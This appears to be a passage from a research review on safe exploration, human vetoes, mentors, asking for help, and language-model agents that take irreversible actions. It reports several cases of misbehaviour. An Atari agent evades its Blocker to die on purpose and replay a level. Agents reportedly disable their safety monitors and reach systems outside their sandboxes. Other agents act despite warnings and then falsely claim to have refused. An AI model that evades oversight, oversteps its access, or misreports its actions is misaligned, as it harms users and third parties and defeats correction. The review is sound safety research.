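*Learning When Not to Learn*, which Sarah Liaw wrote with Plaut, points out that a known slack and a bounded cost let an agent explore quite aggressively. Suppose that a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, the safe policy crashes in 2% of episodes, and the limit is 5%. The agent could then follow a completely unknown policy in 3% of episodes. Even if this policy always crashed, the expected cost would be

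$$0.97 \times 0.02 + 0.03 \times 1 = 0.0494$$

"Zero constraint violation" therefore doesn't mean zero crashes. An agent that stays exactly at the 5% limit has a 99% chance of crashing at least once in 100 episodes. This may be acceptable for a laboratory robot that someone can repair between attempts, but not for an agent that can't recover from a crash.

Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows a safe policy exists but not what it is. They bound its total cost above the limit by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of episodes. However, episodes below the limit cancel out those above it in this total, so the total can be low even if some episodes were dangerous. The bound can also be very large, even for a small problem. With ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a slack of 1, it is more than 100 million before constant factors.

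### A valley the agent never enters

Consider three squares in a row, one metre apart. The agent starts at a camp. A ledge leads from there to a valley with twice the camp's reward:

| Square | Reward per step | Safety value above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Camp | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Ledge | 0 | 0.05 |
| Valley | 1 | 0.10 |

In fact the agent can cross safely in both directions. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the valley is worth 0.9 and staying at the camp is worth 0.5.

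Suppose an agent with Moldovan and Abbeel's restriction thinks there is an 80% chance that it can climb back out of the valley, and it can't find out for certain by looking from the camp or the ledge. At a safety level of 1, it never goes in. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grids, an agent passed up a move with the same 80% chance of return, even though the exploration bonuses were much higher on the other side.

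SafeMDP also avoids the valley, but because it can't prove the valley is safe. If $L$ is 0.1 per metre, the agent can infer from the value at the camp that everything within 1.5 metres is safe, including the ledge. From the value at the ledge, it can infer safety only within half a metre, and the valley is a full metre away. More measurements won't help, because the agent already knows both values and they are too low for that proof.

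An agent with a known constraint that forbids the ledge never crosses it either. But a constrained agent with a safe policy and some slack can cross in a small share of episodes, find that nothing bad happens, and then cross every time. It gives up the valley only if the real risk of a fall is too high. If each crossing had a 5% chance of a fall and the limit were 1% per episode, the agent could cross in at most one episode in five, however much reward the valley offered.

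An agent that never enters the valley falls 0.4 short of the optimal value at every step it spends at the camp, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The "try everything" lemma therefore doesn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues classify methods that stay close to a return path or to familiar states as "bounded exploration".

### A person with a veto

If the designers can't state a safety limit in advance, a person can supply one by blocking dangerous actions as they come up. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. The agent had to avoid moving its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

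For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame. Whenever the agent was about to cause one of these "catastrophes", the person replaced its action with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and used it in the person's place for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With a person and then the Blocker overseeing them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the agents still died, but the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

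An earlier version of the Blocker had failed in Road Runner after 16 million frames. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The training data probably contained nothing that looked like this. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

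Large penalties alone never completely stopped agents from causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent seemed to forget how bad the forbidden zone was. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

The three games were chosen to be easy to supervise, since the person could prevent each catastrophe just before it happened. Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour for harder cases from the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker had to learn from. For Pong, this gave

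$$0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one only about once every 100,000 observations, so the same calculation gives about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the estimate was at least a year. A safer agent makes the Blocker slower to train, because the person has to wait longer for examples.

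Later work in robotics mostly tried to use the person's time better. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such systems, including one that uses novelty and risk to decide when a person should take over and another that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. Its own system trains a separate agent to decide when to intervene and what to do, and keeps the person as a last resort.

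### How little an agent can start with

Most of the theory from 2025 and 2026 still assumes a safe starting point but relaxes other assumptions. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the agent starts in a known safe set and learns how its actions affect the state, which SafeMDP must be given in advance. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends safe-region expansion to environments with random transitions.

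Other methods start from a safe policy. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent returns to this policy whenever it is too uncertain. The agent must also know how quickly costs and transitions can change. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that doesn't know the costs follows a known safe policy while it estimates them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves for its setting that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries stays within the constraints by a fixed margin.

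Liaw and Plaut's agent needs less starting knowledge than the others. At each step it sees an input and either follows an existing policy or does nothing. Doing nothing always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The agent has no mentor and doesn't know which inputs are dangerous. It knows only that the policy does well on one familiar input, that doing nothing is safe, and that the policy's reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs.

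The agent draws a region of radius $\ln T$ around the familiar input, where $T$ is the number of steps, and does nothing outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and follows the policy in each one until the data show that doing so loses reward. SafeMDP, by contrast, avoids a state until it has proof that the state is safe. This agent can risk trying untested cubes because no single error inside the region is very large. With a million steps and $L = 1$, it can lose at most about 14 units of reward at once.

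When the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution on $n$ dimensions, the regret is at most on the order of

$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\bar\nu(\ln T)$$

where $\bar\nu(\ln T)$ is the probability that an input falls outside the region. This grows more slowly than $T$, but the bound is loose. Even with one dimension, no inputs outside the region and all constants set to 1, it is worse than the regret of an agent that never acts until $T$ reaches about 25 million.

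The result also doesn't cover traps, because the agent's actions don't affect which inputs come next. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any single loss stops being catastrophic if $T$ is large enough, and they suggest inescapable states as a better model for future work. In such a model, the assumption that doing nothing is safe would be much harder to satisfy. Doing nothing is safe for a parked car, but for one already travelling at 100 km/h, the designers would have to supply a policy that brings it safely to a stop.

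## Where the answers part, and whether their assumptions hold for trained systems

Every answer to the problem of unrecoverable mistakes assumes something about the environment, the agent's beliefs or the people who supervise it. Giving a person a veto, the last approach in the table, has experimental support but no theorem.

| Answer | Assumes | Guarantees | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat errors as recoverable | Past mistakes stop mattering in the long run | Sublinear regret | Any protection from traps |
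| Trust a Bayesian prior | The prior reflects the real dangers | The highest average value under that prior | Any guarantee for the particular environment the agent is in |
| Let a mentor explore (Mentee) | The mentor avoids disasters, and the true environment and mentor policy are among the agent's hypotheses | In the limit, at least the mentor's value and a vanishing probability of asking | Safety when the agent acts for itself, and any deadline |
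| Act on the worst credible case | The same, plus a very wide class of world-models | The agent is probably never the first to cause an event from a broad class | Tractable computation, and many useful actions that have no precedent |
| Imitate the mentor | The mentor's policy is among the hypotheses | Events that the mentor makes very unlikely stay unlikely | The chance to outperform the mentor |
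| Ask the mentor in unfamiliar states | Local generalization, a learnable mentor and a perfect measure of distance | Sublinear regret and sublinear queries | Efficiency when many numbers describe a state |
| Stay where a way back or a safety limit is known | A safe starting point and some knowledge of how danger varies | With high probability, no violation of the chosen limit | All reward outside the region the agent can prove safe |
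| Let a person veto actions | The person recognises each danger in time | Nothing proved | Protection from dangers the person doesn't recognise |

An agent can't safely test most of these assumptions itself, so researchers have to judge them by argument and by experiments on systems whose failures are recoverable.

### Does an agent have to consider every computable environment?

The theorem about destruction and incapacity applies only to agents that must eventually act optimally in every computable environment, including those in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter on Cohen's forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* questioned this premise by objecting that we know these laws won't change.

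Cohen replied that more realistic forms of uncertainty still force us to choose between giving up knowledge and destroying ourselves. He gave the example of slowing down science in certain areas, which would be the safe option.

The proof uses environments that match the true one until the agent has tried something $n$ times, and then give maximum reward forever. None of these needs new laws of physics. In an everyday case, somebody may have decided to reward the agent after its 500th pull of a lever, or the lever may work a counter that opens a door. An agent can be certain about physics and still be quite uncertain whether either is true.

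Knowledge about the lever itself is more useful. Suppose the designers can rule out every environment in which the reward starts after the $N$th pull. By the argument, the agent then has to pull the lever only $N$ times. If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has about a 90% chance of surviving 10 pulls, but only about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. So the commenter's objection works where people know a lot about a particular danger, but not where they only know how nature behaves in general.

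The danger comes from requiring an agent to be optimal in every environment in a wide class, not from having it consider a wide class. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also needs a wide class, because its precedent theorem holds only if the agent considers copies of the true environment in which an unprecedented event ends all reward. Suppose two agents both consider a copy in which the next pull of a lever brings maximum reward forever and another in which it brings zero reward forever. The asymptotically optimal agent must pull the lever, because it has to be nearly optimal in the first copy. The pessimistic agent judges the pull by the second copy, if that copy is credible, and leaves the lever alone.

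Another commenter proposed keeping the wide class but comparing the agent with weaker rivals. If the best policy takes a thousand symbols to write down and the rivals may use only a hundred, no rival can contain the right answer. But the commenter noted that obvious classes, such as polynomial-time algorithms, include programs that pick the best answer by luck. Even a very short program can do this in the heaven-or-hell environment, where "always choose $\alpha$" is about as simple as a policy can be and is perfect in one of the two versions.

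No experiment can show which environments an agent should consider possible. A useful result would be a class of environments that designers can defend for a real task, with a proof of how many times an agent must try something dangerous in that class. Kosoy's agent avoids doing so in finite-state environments, but only with the help of a mentor who never enters a trap.

### A mentor who acts or a supervisor who vetoes

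If a person can help the agent, designers have to decide how. Mentee's mentor acts in the agent's place, while in the experiments of Saunders and colleagues, the agent acts and a supervisor blocks dangerous actions.

Cohen and colleagues prefer the mentor in complex environments because a supervisor may not recognise the danger in a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions that no person would carry out.

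Whether this makes the veto worse depends on how often the agent proposes such sequences. Let $p$ be the probability that a mentor in control would cause a certain disaster during some period. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent would propose the disastrous sequence in the same period, and $m$ the probability that the supervisor would fail to block it. The veto is safer if

$$q\,m < p$$

Suppose the sequence is so strange that a person would carry it out with a probability of only one in a million, while the agent has a 1% chance of proposing it. To keep the risk below the person's, the supervisor must miss fewer than one in 10,000 such proposals. The supervisor can miss far more when the mistake is an ordinary slip, such as braking too late in the rain. If the mentor and the agent each have a 1% chance of making that slip, a supervisor who misses half of the agent's slips halves the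 risk.

For an asymptotically optimal agent, the comparison favours the mentor in the long run if the mentor's risk is zero. Such an agent proposes every recurring sequence infinitely often, so a supervisor with a fixed chance of missing a dangerous sequence will eventually let it through.

The veto has advantages that this formula leaves out. A supervisor can judge some actions they could not perform, and the agent can discover good policies that no mentor would have shown it. A mentor who takes over may also have no safe action left.

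The Atari experiments are only indirect evidence. The Blocker failed to recognise an unusual way of dying in Road Runner, which resembles the failure Cohen and colleagues expect, but the Blocker was a neural network, not a person.

Language-model agents show the opposite pattern from the one Cohen and colleagues describe. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a user asked an agent to cancel a named customer's flight reservation. The search displayed one reservation but reported that two matched. Most agents could say how many there were when asked separately, yet most of those agents still acted on the displayed reservation in at least a quarter of their runs. They recognised the problem more reliably than they avoided it, which is a reason to have a second model do the checking.

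How the checker looks for errors also matters. Oh and Ok (2026) argue in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that a wrong action often passes every check of whether it is right. In their procedure, BlackSwan, the agent predicts what an action will do, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests each one using earlier observations or further actions that change nothing. It takes the action only if the tests refute them all. On difficult tasks from the AppWorld benchmark, BlackSwan's success rate was 14.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative with the model's thinking mode on, and 25.2 points higher with it off. These figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show how many irreversible errors the procedure prevented.

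A warning in a search result is also much easier to recognise than a long and strange sequence of commands. A direct test of the claim about people would need two versions of the same task. In one, people do the task themselves, and researchers count how often they cause harm. In the other, researchers hide harmful sequences of different lengths among an agent's actions, and people approve or block the actions. Cohen and colleagues would be right if people almost never caused the harm themselves but let more of it through as the sequences became longer and less familiar.

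### Agents that ask too late

Whichever role the person has, the agent often has to decide when to call for help. For their bounds, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can perfectly measure how far a new state is from familiar ones. Experiments on trained agents suggest that they fall far short of this.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

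The researchers trained a second agent on the test levels to serve as the mentor. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 of these levels with different rules for asking for help. Five rules depended on how sure the agent was of its next action. For example, it might ask whenever the probability of its most probable action was lower than in 80% of the training steps. The agent did better with each of these five rules than with no help, even when it asked very rarely.

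But the agent mostly asked for help when it had reached the wall at the far right and found no coin there, and rarely as it passed the coin. In CoinRun, this means the agent fails the level. In an environment with a real trap, it would already be in the trap when it asked.

Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, a neural network that flags inputs unlike those in the training data. It did better than the confidence rules when given the agent's internal representation of the scene, but only slightly better when given the raw image. Neither version clearly beat an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, probably because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the mistake.

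To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues also trained two rules for when to ask for help directly on the test levels, which would be impossible for most real applications. One rule received the raw image and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal representation. It asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and it asked mostly near ledges. Both did much better than asking at random. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation leaves out the coin entirely. Running to the right had always been enough, so training did not require the agent to represent the coin.

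This is a serious problem for the assumption of local generalization. Two scenes that differ only in the coin's position require different actions, but the agent represents them almost identically. A distance measure built on that representation would classify the new scene as familiar, so the agent wouldn't ask for help.

### Nineteen environments and a simpler detector

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five simulated robot tasks. The trained agent, called the novice, again had no access to the expert or the test tasks during training. At each step a rule chose whether the novice or the expert was in control, so control could also return to the novice. The score subtracted a penalty for the expert's time and combined the results for several penalty sizes.

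Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 rules. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Random asking again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple confidence rules significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

A designer has to choose a threshold before seeing the test tasks, so Danesh and colleagues simulated the test. They trained a deliberately weak novice on only some of the training tasks, used the original novice as the expert, and selected the rule that worked best for this pair. Using the real test instead hardly improved the results in most environments, but replacing the candidate rules with neural networks trained on the test tasks improved them substantially in 10 of the 19. The simple rules are therefore the main weakness, because most environments had a good time to ask the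 expert that could not be identified by a threshold on confidence or novelty.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *DEEDEE*. Their detector uses two statistics: an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. On standard tests of unfamiliar dynamics in reinforcement learning, it matched or beat more elaborate detectors. Its average accuracy was about five percentage points above strong baselines, and it used about 600 times less computation. They suggest that many kinds of anomaly show up in a few simple statistics.

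These results are consistent with the CoinRun experiment. A worn joint changes how a robot moves at every step, so even a simple average will change, whereas a coin in the wrong place changes only a few pixels. A detector can also classify an episode correctly but raise the alarm after the step that mattered. For unrecoverable mistakes, the useful measure would be how often the agent asks for help before its last safe opportunity passes, when it faces dangers that the detector's designers didn't know about.

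### Language models and irreversible actions

Language-model agents often act when they shouldn't, even though they have the relevant information. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or two contradictory records, which means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

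The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. The models handled 80.6% of tasks correctly when they should act, but only 59.1% when they should hold back. They were no more careful when a task called for a change, correctly holding back in 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of the tasks that only called for a report.

When the warning appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's output. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in grid worlds described in text, where some failures seem to come from how a model turns information into action rather than from missing information.

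The newest models do much better on at least one kind of warning. Zhao and colleagues gave 36 earlier agents, and later Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, 16 kinds of task like the flight reservation. The only action available was irreversible, and the prompt described the agent's role but didn't urge caution. When just one record matched, the earlier agents acted in 80% of runs and the newest models in 96% to 100%. The table shows how often they acted when two records matched and the agent could not know which one the user meant:

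| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models always opened the second record when the search count included it, and then never acted. More reasoning had the same effect in an older model, gpt-oss-120b. When Zhao and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%. At high effort, it acted in under 5% of runs with two matching records, but still acted in nearly all runs with one.

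If everything the agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, its probability of acting before it asks a question must also be the same, which explains the first row of the table. The same argument applies in the heaven-or-hell environment, where nothing the agent can observe distinguishes the two actions. Improving the model cannot solve this problem. The agent has to run a search that reveals the other record or ask the user.

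Telling an agent to be careful can't replace this information, because an agent that can't tell the cases apart will act less in all of them. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the prompt that limited the agents to what the user's words authorised. When the search showed a count of two, the earlier agents then acted in 9% of runs instead of 54%, but most of them also acted less when there was just one record. When the search hid the second record, each agent's rate of acting with the new line differed by at most nine percentage points between one matching record and two.

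A person who states an assumption can help the agent check it. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete or deactivate something that a count in the search result showed was still in use. The 27 earlier agents that acted reliably when there was no problem went ahead 67% of the time when the user said nothing about this, and 28% of the time when the user wrongly said that it was not in use. But in the reservation tasks, the false statement "there is only one" raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78% among the 18 agents that Zhao and colleagues compared. Agents seem to check a claim more readily when it is about the record in front of them than when it is about a record they haven't opened.

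These results are encouraging for dangers that leave a visible sign, but they provide little evidence about the case that matters most for the theorem, an action whose danger nobody has recorded. A test of that case would use hazards that don't appear in the tool's output in any form the model has encountered before, and would compare how often the model asks in hazardous situations and in equally new harmless ones.

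### Whether training really allows resets

Developers mostly train agents in games and simulators that they can reset. Language-model agents practise in *sandboxes*, isolated environments where tools appear to work but their effects are supposed to stay inside. This isolation was useful in the AgentAbstain tests, where three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

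If the isolation is complete, the reset assumption holds by construction, and an agent can make the same fatal error a million times and lose only computing time. Plaut and colleagues accept that one could train agents entirely under such conditions. They object that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations once people use it, and that models often behave unpredictably in such situations. In one small example, CoinRun, the agent reliably collected the coin in training, and unlimited restarts on the training levels would never have revealed that it was really learning to run to the right.

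The isolation may also be incomplete. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that in 2026 AI developers disclosed cases in which agents under test had reached real systems outside their test environments. This weakens the reset assumption, because a developer can restore its own sandbox but can't undo everything that happens to somebody else's systems. For the people outside, an agent's mistakes during training or testing can then be permanent, as they can be for an agent with a single life and no resets.

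The disclosures don't confirm the theorem, however, because current systems don't meet its premises. No current system is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, and Lattimore and Hutter's computability result shows that no program can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Many systems also stop learning once they are deployed. The agents in the CoinRun experiment, for example, had fixed neural networks during the test. Such a system still reacts to what it observes, but it doesn't keep trying everything in case the next attempt brings more reward. A deployed language model usually receives no reward either, so it isn't clear what the No Heaven assumption would mean for it.

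An agent can do unrecoverable damage without meeting any of these premises if it has access to something fragile and a reason to act on it, such as a misunderstood instruction. The theorem becomes more relevant if developers build systems that keep learning from reward in the real world and reward them for exploring. Even then, it would describe what happens in the limit to an ideal agent that no program can fully match. For a real system trained on a limited class of environments, it is more useful to calculate how many dangerous tries that class makes worthwhile.

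Resets also help only if somebody knows one is needed. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a version of the reservation task in which the action was reversible and a tool could restore the record. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. A user who doesn't hear about the second reservation has no reason to restore the first.

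Some agents in the AgentAbstain tests gave false reassurance. In 115 runs, 2.6% of those in which they should have held back, they were judged to have refused in words, but in most of these runs they had already taken the action. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, this happened in roughly one in ten of the tasks that called for a change.

Developers could provide better evidence on the reset assumption than these small experiments do. They could publish how many actions during training and testing affected anything outside the sandbox, how long it took someone to notice, and how much of the effect they could reverse.
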